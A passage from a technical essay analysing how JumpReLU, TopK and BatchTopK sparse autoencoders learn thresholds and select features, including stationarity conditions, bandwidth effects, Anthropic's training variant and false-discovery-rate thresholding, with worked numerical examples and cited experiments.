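When the noise is in the input, all the denoising comes from the penalty, and training reaches a threshold of √λ. At λ = 4 this threshold is 2, which gives an error in the magnitude of 0.383, almost 50% above the minimum for a hard threshold. If the noise standard deviation doubled, the best threshold would rise from 2.82 to 6.58, but training would still reach 2.

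### Between the two cases

A trained SAE probably lies between these cases. Reconstructing the other features removes much of the interference, but the residual still contains interference from active features that fall below their thresholds and from features missing from the dictionary.

Let ρ be the fraction of a score's noise that stays in the residual on average. At the threshold, the expected residual along d is then η*(θ) + ρ(θ − η*(θ)), and the condition becomes

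2θ × [η*(θ) + ρ(θ − η*(θ))] − θ² = λ.

We can ask which penalty makes training stop at the best hard threshold, θ_best. Substituting η*(θ) = θ/2 gives

λ = ρ × θ_best².

If the reconstruction removes all the noise, the right penalty is zero. If it removes none, the right penalty for the weak example is 2.82² ≈ 8, and if it removes half, about 4. For a feature with the same slab that is active on 0.1 percent of inputs, the best threshold is 4.29, so the corresponding penalties are about 18 and 9. Unless ρ is zero, one λ cannot be right for both features. JumpReLU lets each feature have its own threshold, but the shared penalty limits how close training can bring each threshold to its best value.

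### How the penalty removes weak features

If the penalty is large enough, a feature may have no stable threshold at all. Take a feature whose magnitude is always A when it is active, and suppose again that reconstruction removes the noise. The posterior mean can't exceed A, so

2θη*(θ) − θ² ≤ 2θA − θ² = A² − (θ − A)² ≤ A².

If λ is larger than A², the left side is below λ at every θ. Raising the threshold then always lowers the average loss, so θ rises until no score reaches it and the feature dies. This happens because a correct activation reduces the squared error by at most A² but adds a penalty of λ.

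Noise slightly lowers the limit on λ. With A = 3, p = 0.1 and noise variance 1, there is no stable threshold above λ of about 8.3, compared with A² = 9 without noise. The threshold is 2.00 at λ = 0, 2.49 at λ = 4 and 3.22 at λ = 8, where JumpReLU misses the feature on more than half of the inputs that contain it.

A stable threshold doesn't guarantee that the feature survives either. At λ = 4, the same condition has a second solution at about 5.24, and a threshold that starts above this value rises instead of falling. Few scores lie that high, so the threshold would rise slowly.

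If the noise is part of the input, a stationary threshold exists for every λ, but the feature still almost stops firing at about the same λ. With A = 3, λ = 16 puts the threshold at 4, which only 16 percent of active inputs reach, and λ = 25 puts it at 5, which about 2 percent reach.

A feature with a wide slab loses its weaker activations first. In the weak example, the threshold at λ = 25 keeps only about 8 percent of the inputs on which the feature is active. These are mostly inputs with magnitudes above 5, so the feature looks rarer and stronger in the SAE's output than it is.

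Rajamanoharan and colleagues normalise activation vectors so that their mean squared length is 1. Training with λ = 0.001 would then discard any feature of fixed magnitude that supplies less than about 0.1 percent of the average squared length when it is active. How often the feature is active hardly matters, because the sparsity penalty and the reduction in reconstruction error both arise only when the feature passes the threshold.

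These calculations hold the dictionary direction fixed. In a real SAE, a dictionary entry can also change direction, so it may stay active by representing something stronger. This may partly explain why Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead entries in their JumpReLU SAEs. A low count of dead entries doesn't show that the SAE still represents weak features, because an entry may have moved from a weak feature to a combination of several features. *Sparse but Wrong* finds such combinations in toy models when L0 is too low, because entries that mix correlated features then reconstruct the input better than entries that match the true features.

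### What the encoder learns

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an L0 penalty that trains only the thresholds and sends no gradient to the encoder or decoder. They compare their method with TopK, since in both the encoder and decoder learn only to reconstruct the input.

This determines the slope α and offset β of the line αz + β that the SAE reports above its threshold. Only scores that pass send a gradient to α and β. At the point where both gradients are zero,

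E[(αz + β − d · r) × z | kept] = 0

E[αz + β − d · r | kept] = 0.

These are the equations for a least-squares line through the kept scores, with d · r as the quantity to predict.

When the other features' reconstructions remove the noise, the line predicts the true magnitude. Training then produces some of the shrinkage that corrects for noise. With λ = 4 in the weak example, solving for the line and the threshold together gives a threshold of 3.11 on the original score and an output of about z − 0.61 above that threshold.

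When the noise is part of the input, the target is the score itself, so α is 1 and β is 0. Training then leads to hard thresholding at √λ, which does not correct for noise in scores above the threshold.

A positive L0 penalty λ also forces the output to jump at the threshold. If v is the output at the threshold, the stationarity condition is 2vη* − v² = λ, where η* is evaluated at the original score where the feature switches on. A line that rises from zero has v = 0 there, which satisfies the condition only if λ = 0. When λ is positive, v must exceed λ/(2η*). The best line for the weak example has no jump, so training with an L0 penalty can't reach it.

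### What the backward pass leaves out

Changing the encoder affects both how large a feature's outputs are when they pass the threshold and which scores pass it. The backward pass of Rajamanoharan and colleagues includes only the first effect. Their pseudo-code uses the substitute derivatives for θ, but for the score it uses the ordinary derivative, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

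This omission does no harm for the encoder bias once the threshold θ is stationary. Raising the bias slightly brings the same scores above the threshold as lowering θ by the same amount, so the omitted gradient is the negative of the gradient with respect to θ, which is zero at a stationary threshold.

Encoder weights are different. If the weights change by a small vector u, the score changes by u · x, which varies between inputs. The omitted gradient is

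−E[(2θ(d · r) − θ² − λ) × x | z = θ] × f(θ).

At a stationary threshold, the bracket averages to zero, but its product with x may not. This leaves the covariance between x and the benefit of keeping the feature, among inputs whose score is exactly θ. The covariance vanishes if the weights are only rescaled, because u · x is then the same for all of these inputs, but it generally doesn't vanish if the encoder direction rotates.

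For example, suppose two inputs both score exactly θ, but one contains the feature and the other scores θ because of a neighbouring feature. Turning the encoder away from the neighbour would let the first pass and stop the second. The omitted gradient would push the encoder to turn this way, but the actual backward pass does not account for the change in which inputs pass. The encoder may still learn to avoid the neighbour because interference on inputs well above the threshold makes their magnitudes less accurate.

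### How many scores train a threshold

Everything so far concerns the exact gradient of the average loss. In practice, training estimates this gradient from the scores that fall within a narrow window, whose width is called the bandwidth. Rajamanoharan et al. say that the estimate is noisy if the bandwidth is too small and biased if it is too large. He et al. list the bandwidth as an extra setting to choose, because it affects how faithful the threshold gradient is.

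Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on a bandwidth of 0.001 and batches of 4,096 inputs. For activation vectors with 4,096 dimensions and a mean squared length of 1, the score along a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. If that is the noise level in the scalar model, the bandwidth is 0.064 noise standard deviations. This is only a guide, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others.

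With the threshold at 2.82, the weak example has about four scores per batch in this window. The feature active on 0.1 percent of inputs, with its threshold at 4.29, has an expected 0.024 scores per batch, or one every 42 batches, so its threshold gets no gradient on most steps.

The few scores that do contribute can have large weights of opposite sign. With θ = 2.82 and λ = 0, an absent feature that scores just above the threshold has a weight of about −16, which pushes the threshold up. A feature of magnitude 4 that scores just below the threshold has a weight of about +23, which pushes it down. The estimate is accurate only when it averages over many such scores.

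Long training provides them, since the rare feature would have about 46,000 scores in its window over the 8 billion tokens that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on medical text with the same bandwidth, a batch size of 2,048 and 49 million tokens in total. Under the same assumptions, the feature would have fewer than 300 scores in its window. Rare features in a short run may therefore have thresholds that still depend on their initial values.

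A wider window collects more scores but moves the stopping point. For λ = 0 and a noise-free residual, the gradient estimate averages to zero when

average of η*(z) over the window = average of the feature's own output over the window,

where both averages weight each score by its density. There are more scores on the lower side of the window, and η* bends sharply across it, so the solution moves away from the best threshold. With a bandwidth of two noise standard deviations, the threshold in the weak example settles at 2.48 instead of 2.82, and the error rises from 0.262 to 0.280. The rare feature's threshold falls from 4.29 to 3.90. At 0.064 standard deviations, the bias is negligible.

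So the wide window raises the common feature's error by 7 percent, but it contains about 80 times as many of that feature's scores, because it is about 30 times as wide and scores are much denser towards its lower end. That trade-off may be worthwhile for rare features in a short run. A separate bandwidth for each feature would suit both common and rare features better, but would require a rule for setting each bandwidth during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest looking to the density estimation literature, which has methods for choosing bandwidths automatically.

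When θ is below ε/2, the window extends past zero and includes negative scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by applying a ReLU to the scores first, and they keep θ positive by training its logarithm.

### Thresholds that start too low

The logarithm also affects how quickly training moves the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001. With the same conversion, the best threshold for the weak example would be about 0.044, 44 times the starting value, so log θ has to rise by about 3.8.

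The optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients so that a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate, here 0.00007, at each step. At that pace the climb takes about 54,000 steps, or 220 million tokens, even if every step is in the right direction. This is a rough estimate, and the encoder can shorten the climb by lowering its bias. But the estimate suggests that L0 may stay high long after training starts, and that a run can end before the thresholds reach any stationary point.

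Two other experiments are consistent with this. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained a small network that steers a language model by adjusting sparse features, and tried JumpReLU in it, with thresholds trained using straight-through gradient estimates. The thresholds learned effectively only at learning rates about a thousand times higher than the other weights could tolerate. With limited tuning, the JumpReLU version also failed to beat one with a plain L1 penalty.

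*SynthSAEBench* had more success with the original training method on artificial data. It set both the initial threshold and the bandwidth to 1.0 and reports few dead entries. Its activation vectors have 768 dimensions and an average length of 28, so a score along a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1. The thresholds therefore started at about one noise standard deviation, compared with 0.064 in the conversion above, and needed to rise much less.

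### Aiming for a chosen L0

The final L0 depends on λ in a way that is hard to predict before training. *SynthSAEBench* deals with this by adjusting the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe another approach, which replaces the count with

λ × (number of active features/T − 1)²,

where T is the target. O'Neill and colleagues also use a quadratic penalty of this kind, with a target of 20 for their smaller model.

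The quadratic penalty changes the stationarity condition. On an input with m other active features, switching on one more changes the penalty by

λ × (2(m − T) + 1)/T².

With λ = 1 and T = 20, activating one more feature raises the penalty by 0.0275 when 25 others are active and lowers it by 0.0225 when 15 are. The average of this change over inputs where the feature's score is at its threshold replaces the constant λ in the stationarity condition. Features that tend to appear alongside many others therefore end up with higher thresholds than features that appear with few, even if their noise and slabs are the same. L0 can also match the target while individual thresholds are wrong, and noise added to the scores can push L0 off the target, as happened in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*.

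### Anthropic's variant

The AI company Anthropic trains JumpReLU SAEs differently. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the method in an informal note, and say that they have not tested every choice separately. The main differences are:

| | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Conerly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on an output f | λ if f is above zero | λ × tanh(4f × length of d) |
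| Parameters that the penalty trains | thresholds only | all |
| Typical length of an activation vector | 1 | √n, for n dimensions |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Increase of λ from zero | over the first 10,000 steps | over the whole run |

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With a decoder direction of length 1, the penalty is 38 percent of λ for an output of 0.1, 96 percent for 0.5 and more than 99.9 percent for 1. For most outputs, it is almost the same as a count of nonzero outputs, but it has a slope and so can provide a gradient for training the encoder. The slope is steep only for small outputs, so the penalty pushes these towards zero while causing almost none of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty would cause in large outputs.

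Conerly and colleagues write that the gradient flows through the straight-through estimator to all parameters, but their printed derivative for the score is the ordinary one, with no kernel around the threshold. If their code matches the printed formulas, the encoder learns from the slope of the penalty on active features but gets no gradient for changing which scores pass the threshold. Providing that gradient would require a kernel term in the score's derivative as well.

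The stationarity conditions derived above don't apply directly to a tanh penalty. A straight-through gradient uses the slope of tanh at the current output, but the penalty actually changes by its full height at the threshold. The two agree for a count penalty because its substitute derivative is defined with the correct height. They can differ a lot for tanh, so √λ doesn't reliably predict where these thresholds stop.

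The bandwidth is larger even after accounting for the difference in units. When activation vectors have length √n, the score along a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1, so the window covers one noise standard deviation on each side of the threshold. With the larger batches, a window centred on the best hard threshold would contain about 1,600 scores per batch for the weak example and about 20 for the rare feature, compared with 4 and 0.024 under the original settings. The new settings therefore increase bias but greatly reduce noise.

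Conerly and colleagues also add a small penalty whenever a feature doesn't fire, proportional to the gap between the feature's value and its threshold. Its coefficient is only 0.000003, but they found it extremely helpful in reducing dead features. A calculation suggests why such a small penalty can matter. If we measure the gap from the pre-activation and add this term to an exact L0 gradient, then for a rarely active feature λ − 0.000003/f(θ) replaces λ in the condition for a stationary threshold, where f(θ) is the density at the threshold. In the weak example the density is about 0.015, so the correction is only 0.0002. For a dying feature with a density of one in ten million, the correction is 30, which exceeds the default λ of 20, so the net penalty is negative and the threshold comes back down.

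Conerly and colleagues also start training differently. They choose the encoder biases so that about 10,000 features initially fire on each input, then raise λ gradually until the end of training. The thresholds therefore approach their final values from a state in which far too many features are active. *Sparse but Wrong* tested whether the direction matters, using BatchTopK on artificial data with 11 active features on average. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many incorrect ones at the end.

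### An L0 that settles near the true value

*Sparse but Wrong* also trained JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's method on the same artificial data, which had 50 perpendicular features with correlated activity in 100 dimensions. L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients, which the paper attributes to the training method.

The stationarity condition suggests that the result may be partly due to the data. Perpendicular features don't interfere, so a good encoder gives absent features scores near zero and active ones much higher scores. Any threshold in the gap keeps the same features, so L0 hardly changes when λ moves the threshold within it.

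The same calculation can include noise for the original L0 penalty. Suppose a feature is active on 10 percent of inputs, always with magnitude A = 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. As λ rises from 0 to 8.5, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.3, but the share of scores kept falls only from 10.0 to 9.2 percent. Just above λ = 9, the feature dies. L0 therefore stays near the true value for almost every λ below A², then drops to zero.

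In the weak example, which has no gap between absent and active scores, the share of scores kept falls from 4.2 to 2.5 percent as λ goes from 0 to 9 and is never close to the true 10 percent. If a language model's features have noisy scores and a wide range of magnitudes, L0 should change noticeably with λ. If L0 instead held steady across a range of penalties, that would suggest that many features have a gap, which is also when a hard threshold loses least.

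## What changes when the number of active features is fixed?

JumpReLU training fixes a threshold for each feature, so the number of active features varies from input to input, whereas TopK fixes the number and the threshold varies. The choice makes little difference to the estimates when there are many similar features, but a large difference when active features are well above the noise. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

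### TopK as a hard threshold

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, write TopK as a hard threshold at each input's k-th largest score. Equivalently, a feature is among the top k exactly when its score exceeds the k-th largest score among the other features. If all features and noises are independent, this cutoff is independent of the feature's own score. For that feature, TopK is then a hard threshold at a random height, and its error is the usual hard-threshold error averaged over the heights.

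To see how much the height varies, take n features with the same frequency, noise and slab, and let θ be the level that k scores exceed on average. If k is much smaller than n, the number of scores above θ has a standard deviation of about √k. There are about n × f(θ) scores per unit of height near θ, where f is the density of scores, so bringing the count back to k moves the threshold by about

√k / (n × f(θ)).

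In the weak-signal example with 10,000 features, the best fixed threshold of 2.82 keeps 416 scores on average, counting both signs. If a TopK rule with k = 416 ranks scores by absolute value, its threshold varies with a standard deviation of only 0.07. This variation adds about 0.0006 to an error of 0.262. With 1,000 features, the standard deviation is 0.21 and the variation adds 0.006, or about 2 percent, to the error.

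### What a fixed count costs

The threshold is stable only if many scores lie near it. Suppose that 10,000 features are each active with probability 0.005, independently. The number of active features then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 7.05. Even if TopK ranks the features perfectly, with k = 50 it includes absent features when fewer than 50 are active and drops active ones when more than 50 are. The true count differs from 50 by 5.6 on average, so TopK misassigns that many features per input on average. It gets the whole set right on only about 6 percent of inputs.

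The next table compares TopK with one fixed threshold that also keeps 50 scores on average. It uses this example with noise of variance 1 added and the same magnitude for every active feature.

| Magnitude | Misassigned per input, TopK | Misassigned per input, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.2 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 5.6 | less than 0.01 |

Fixing the number of features selected does the most damage when there is a gap between the scores of absent and active features, which is also when a hard threshold works best. At magnitude 3, noise causes nearly all the mistakes, and fixing the count adds almost none. At magnitude 10 the gap is wide, so a fixed threshold inside it is almost always right. TopK's threshold instead changes with the number of features that are actually active. With 43 active features it falls to about 3.2, among the largest noise scores, and with 57 it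 rises to about 8.9, among the scores of active features.

The two kinds of forced mistake add different amounts to the squared error. When 43 features of magnitude 10 are active, TopK fills the seven remaining places with the largest noise scores, each of which adds about 12. When 57 are active, it drops seven of them, and each omission adds 100. If the noise standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, a false activation would add only about 0.12, while an omission would still add 100.

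When missing an active feature adds more squared error than a false activation does, the best k is above the average number of active features. In the magnitude-10 example with noise variance 1, the best k is about 59. Using it instead of the average roughly halves the extra squared error but raises the average number of false activations from about 3 to 9 per input.

Omitting active features can also add little error if their magnitudes vary. If magnitudes followed an exponential distribution with mean 10, the weakest seven of 57 active features would have a combined squared magnitude of about 6, compared with 700 when all have magnitude 10. This estimate assumes a perfect ranking, and features that weak would usually rank below the noise anyway.

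A ReLU after TopK can remove some of the false activations that TopK forces, though it made no visible difference in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the k-th largest score is often negative as k grows. When it is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, so the input has fewer than k active features.

The number of active features probably varies more across real inputs than it would if features were independent. If the count had a standard deviation of 20, the perfect ranking would misassign about 16 features per input. Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Most of the inputs with very few active features were beginning-of-text markers, which contain little information. The counts depend on the SAE as well as the language model, so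 they don't directly measure how many true features were present.

### One scale for every feature

TopK ranks features by raw score, but the size of a score isn't a good guide to whether keeping it lowers the error. Keeping a score z instead of dropping it lowers the expected squared error by

2zη*(z) − z²,

which depends on the feature's frequency, noise and slab through the posterior mean η*.

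Suppose two features have the noise and slab of the weak example, but one is active on 10 percent of inputs and the other on 0.1 percent. On some input, the common feature scores 3.2 and the rare one 3.8. Keeping the common feature lowers the expected error by 4.1, while keeping the rare one raises it by 9.9. If TopK has one place left, it keeps the rare feature because that feature has the higher score.

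Differences in noise cause the same problem. If a feature's noise has a standard deviation of 2, its own best threshold would be 6.58, but its score exceeds 2.82 on about 8 percent of the inputs that don't contain it. On those inputs, it can displace features with less noisy scores.

As with the shared threshold, the encoder can correct the ranking by rescaling or shifting a feature's scores, but this also changes the reported magnitudes. Multiplying the rare feature's scores by 0.66 would make the two features' best thresholds equal, and making its decoder direction 1.52 times as long would restore the magnitudes. Gao and colleagues' TopK encoder has no separate bias for each feature, so it has to correct the ranking mostly by rescaling.

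*Priors in Time* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by working out which prior each activation function implies. BatchTopK's prior lets the number of active features vary from input to input, but treats all sets of features of a given size as equally likely. It therefore can't represent some features being more common than others.

### Scores that win are too high on average

Noise helps some scores into the top k, so the scores that TopK keeps overstate the true magnitudes. Tweedie's formula gives the average size of this selection bias. Since z − η*(z) equals −σ²f′(z)/f(z), averaging over all scores above θ gives

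average overstatement = σ² × f(θ) / P(z > θ).

With n similar features, the bias under TopK is about σ² × n × f(θ)/k. In the weak example it is 0.73, the same as for the best fixed threshold. In the example with 10,000 features and k = 50, it is 1.8 at magnitude 3 and 0.33 at magnitude 5. Absent features cause about two thirds of the bias at magnitude 5, even though they fill only a few of the 50 places.

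A learned slope can remove some of this. The best single multiplier for the scores kept in the weak example is 0.86, and it does the following:

| Score | Output with slope 0.86 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.57 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 8.57 | 9.00 |

The slope corrects borderline scores too little and strong scores too much. The posterior mean needs no extra correction for selection because it already averages over the true magnitudes that could have produced the score.

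The same slope also has to work for inputs with many active features and inputs with few. A score of 3 is weaker evidence of a feature when few features are active, so it should shrink more on those inputs. As with JumpReLU, training produces a slope below 1 only to the extent that reconstructing the other features removes the noise. Gao and colleagues found no overall bias when they refitted the magnitudes of a TopK SAE to its inputs (a later section covers this test), but a fit to the input cannot detect noise that is part of the input.

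### The posterior mean when the count is known

Even if we knew that exactly k features were active, the posterior mean would not be TopK. Let rᵢ be the density of feature i's score when the feature is active, divided by its density when absent. If all features are equally likely to be active, the probability of a particular set of k features is proportional to the product of their rᵢ. Feature i's weight, wᵢ, is the total probability of all the sets that contain it. The weights sum to k because every set has k members. Each feature's estimate is its weight times its expected magnitude if active.

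Take four features of which exactly two are active, each with magnitude 3 and noise variance 1:

| Score | Weight | Posterior mean | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.995 | 2.98 | 4.0 |
| 2.6 | 0.647 | 1.94 | 2.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.357 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0 |

The second and third scores are nearly tied, so the posterior mean splits most of one active feature's magnitude between them. Its expected squared error is 4.2, compared with 6.8 for TopK. Correcting the magnitudes of the two features TopK keeps to 3 lowers its error only to 6.5, so most of its disadvantage comes from keeping two features and setting the rest to zero.

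With many features, the weight is close to c × rᵢ/(1 + c × rᵢ), where c is the value that makes the weights sum to k on that input. This is the smooth curve from the earlier posterior mean, with c in place of the prior odds p/(1 − p).

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) train an SAE with a similar method in *SoftSAE*. A small network predicts a feature count for each input from its activation vector. A soft version of TopK then gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to the predicted count, and multiplies each feature's score by its weight. These weights come from a smoothed ranking and aren't probabilities, but they divide places between features with nearly equal scores in the same way.

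Stępień and colleagues had to replace the soft weights with ordinary TopK, using the predicted count, for the last phase of training and afterwards. When the weights were nearly all 0 or 1, the SAE could still encode information in features with extremely small weights, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code. On image embeddings, the predicted count was low for single objects on plain backgrounds and high for pictures that contained text or several objects.

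### BatchTopK lets the count vary

Under BatchTopK, all inputs in a batch share one threshold, but the number of active features can differ between inputs. The threshold also varies much less than TopK's. In the example with magnitude 5, TopK's threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Pooling 4,096 independent inputs divides this by 64, which reduces it to less than 0.01.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the single threshold used after training keeps an input's activations from depending on the rest of its batch. In the magnitude-10 example, this threshold would fall in the gap and make almost no mistakes. It doesn't help with differences between features, which are still compared on one scale.

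BatchTopK's measured benefit over TopK is modest. Bussmann and colleagues report that it had lower reconstruction error on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B at the same average number of active features. Stępień and colleagues found almost no difference on Gemma 2 2B. With k = 40, both designs explained 85.7 percent of the variance, and with k = 20, BatchTopK explained 83.1 percent and TopK 82.8 percent. On image embeddings with k = 100, BatchTopK explained 91.2 percent and TopK 90.4 percent, but BatchTopK used 108 features per input after training, so some of its lead may come from the eight extra features.

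The magnitude-3 row of the table would lead us to expect a small gain, since noise there causes much more error than the fixed count does. But squared reconstruction error could also understate the effect of fixing the count, if the features that TopK wrongly includes have small scores.

### A threshold that adapts to the input

The false-discovery-rate threshold, which an earlier section introduced, chooses the count from the data. Abramovich, Benjamini and colleagues (2005), in *Adapting to Unknown Sparsity by controlling the False Discovery Rate*, apply it as follows:

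1. Sort the n scores by absolute value, largest first.
2. For each rank k, compute the level that pure noise exceeds, in either direction, with probability qk/n, where q is the tolerated share of false discoveries.
3. Find the last rank at which the score is at or above its level, and use that level as a hard threshold.

The false discovery rate rule, run with q = 0.05 on two lists of 10,000 values with noise variance 1, set a different threshold for each. The first list had 10 non-zero values of 5.21, and the rule set a threshold of 4.02 and kept 12 scores, two of them false. The second had 100 non-zero values of 4.52, and the rule set a threshold of 3.54 and kept 84 scores, five of them false. TopK with k = 50 would keep at least 40 false scores from the first list and drop at least 50 true ones from the second.

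A threshold chosen for the wrong sparsity can greatly increase the error. On a list with 10 non-zero values, Abramovich and colleagues found a squared error of 38.8 with the appropriate threshold, 3.72, and 221.1 with a threshold suited to 100 non-zero values, 3.03. They also prove that the worst-case error of false-discovery-rate thresholding approaches the minimax risk over a wide range of sparsity levels as the list grows, provided that the target rate q is at most one half. Above one half, the worst-case error exceeds the minimax risk by a factor that grows with q.

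When an input has more active features, the false-discovery-rate threshold falls, TopK's threshold rises, and BatchTopK's stays the same. If the noise stays the same, the threshold should fall, because each feature is more likely to be active and it takes less evidence to conclude that it is.

In an SAE, however, the noise may change with the number of active features. If the noise is all interference and nothing removes it, doubling the number of active features multiplies its standard deviation by 1.41. In our example, going from 50 to 100 active features would lower a threshold of the form σ√(2 ln(1/p)) by 7 percent if the noise stayed constant, but the extra interference would instead raise it by about 30 percent. TopK's threshold could then move in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount. The false-discovery-rate rule would need a separate noise estimate for each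 input.

### Changing the rule after training

An SAE can use a different rule after training than during it. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs and then tested them with other values of k. Reconstruction kept improving for values slightly above the k used in training, but became substantially worse at larger values. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. This is plausibly because the scores just outside the top k get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so training never makes them accurate magnitudes.

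Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with four times as many active features and given one eighth of the weight, fixed the problem. The resulting SAEs improved steadily as k rose but did slightly worse at the original k.

Gao and colleagues also replaced TopK with a fixed JumpReLU threshold after training. When the average count was below the training k, the threshold gave the same reconstruction error as TopK with the same count. Above the training k, its error was higher. With the extra loss, the two rules gave nearly the same error at every count. Letting the count vary therefore didn't visibly improve reconstruction, although it might have helped if the encoder had been trained with a variable count. Gao and colleagues still thought that using exactly k features per token was probably suboptimal, and would have preferred to constrain only the average.

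### Adding noise before the selection

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* also added noise before the selection in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, as in the JumpReLU SAEs described earlier. The noise was present during and after training. Each SAE had 2,048 features and took its inputs from a one-layer language model, with k = 256 to match JumpReLU's target L0. To measure stability, the study encoded each token twice with fresh noise and divided the number of features selected both times by the number selected at least once. Random selection would give an overlap of 0.067.

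| | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, no noise | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.921 |
| Variance explained, smallest noise | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.785 |
| Overlap, smallest noise | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Variance explained, largest noise | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.340 |
| Overlap, largest noise | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

JumpReLU selected features much more consistently at the smallest noise level, but its advantage in reconstruction was small. At the largest noise level, its L0 fell far below the target, so the number of active features differs in the last two rows. Sharing the budget across a batch didn't make the selection more stable than TopK's.

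The study attributes the instability to the small gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th scores. The median gap was 0.0001 in a TopK SAE trained without noise, while the smallest noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. But a small gap need not be harmful by itself, because swapping two features with almost the same score may not change the expected error much.

Requiring TopK to select a fixed number of features causes damage more directly. At one intermediate noise level, 24 percent of the features it selected had a score of exactly zero before the noise was added, so noise alone had put them in the top 256. A learned threshold can rise above the noise and exclude such features, while TopK must always select 256. The experiment is far from typical, however, because each input used one eighth of the dictionary and the noise was independent for every feature, unlike real interference.

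### Features near the cutoff

Huang and colleagues used paraphrases as a more natural disturbance. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and checked whether the features active for a sentence were still active when it was reworded. They varied k and the dictionary width separately, with three training runs for each of nine combinations.

The chance that a rare feature stayed active fell from 64.5 percent at k = 32 to 59.1 percent at k = 64 and 49.7 percent at k = 128. Dictionary width had little effect. Reconstruction improved as k increased, so rare features were least reliable at k = 128, where reconstruction was best. The share of inputs on which the k-th and next-highest scores were less than 0.01 apart rose from 10 to 54 percent.

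A feature's distance above the cutoff predicted whether it would stay active after a paraphrase. Among the features closest to the cutoff, 94.1 percent dropped out, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest above it. One feature in 128th place was only 0.022 above the cutoff and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the meaning.

An added training loss keeps the features active on a sentence ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase. It raised the survival rate from 46.7 to 55.5 percent on new sentences, with almost no change in reconstruction, but made little difference on Gemma 2 9B.

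Raising k lowers the threshold, which lets in more borderline scores, and lowering a fixed threshold would do the same. Huang and colleagues studied only TopK, so their results don't show that JumpReLU would be more reliable at the same L0. A feature that responds to particular words can also legitimately disappear when the text is paraphrased.

### When L0 is wrong

An L0 that is too low also encourages the mixed directions mentioned earlier. For example, suppose that feature 1 is present on every input and feature 2 on half of them, both with magnitude 1 and with perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂. With k = 1, the correct dictionary has to drop a feature on half of the inputs, for an average squared error of 0.5. A dictionary that holds d₁ and the mixture (d₁ + d₂)/√2 reconstructs every input perfectly, so training on reconstruction would favour it over the correct one.

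*Sparse but Wrong* shows that much weaker correlations have this effect. In one test, five perpendicular features were each active on 40 percent of inputs, for a true L0 of 2, and the first was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away. Its directions for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, the added components were negative too.

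The 50-feature data described earlier has a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained on it with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Someone choosing between SAEs by reconstruction error at that L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Training with an L0 of 5 affected every direction the SAE learned, while training with an L0 of 18 left many directions correct.

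In these results, the best L0 is close to the true count, whereas the best hard threshold in the weak example gives an L0 well below it. Both can hold because the toy features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere and every active one is worth keeping. When scores are noisy, an L0 low enough to give accurate magnitudes may also be low enough to encourage mixed directions, and then no single k would give both accurate magnitudes and unmixed directions.

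The true number of active features in a language model is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* tries to estimate it by measuring how much the learned directions overlap and by testing how well a few features identify known properties of the text. Overlap is relevant because mixing features makes the directions more alike. In BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, performance on the second test peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above the level where the overlap rose sharply. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The overlap measure has a broad minimum in some models, so it is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one.

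JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved similarly on Gemma 2 2B at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better on the text-property test at high L0. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that BatchTopK's shared threshold partly explains the gap. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK directions appeared cleaner than at 200 while others appeared more mixed, as if the threshold were too low for some features and too high for others. Giving each feature its own threshold can avoid this, although the experiment didn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds from other differences between the two training methods.

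## How much can a better activation function help when the noise comes from other features?

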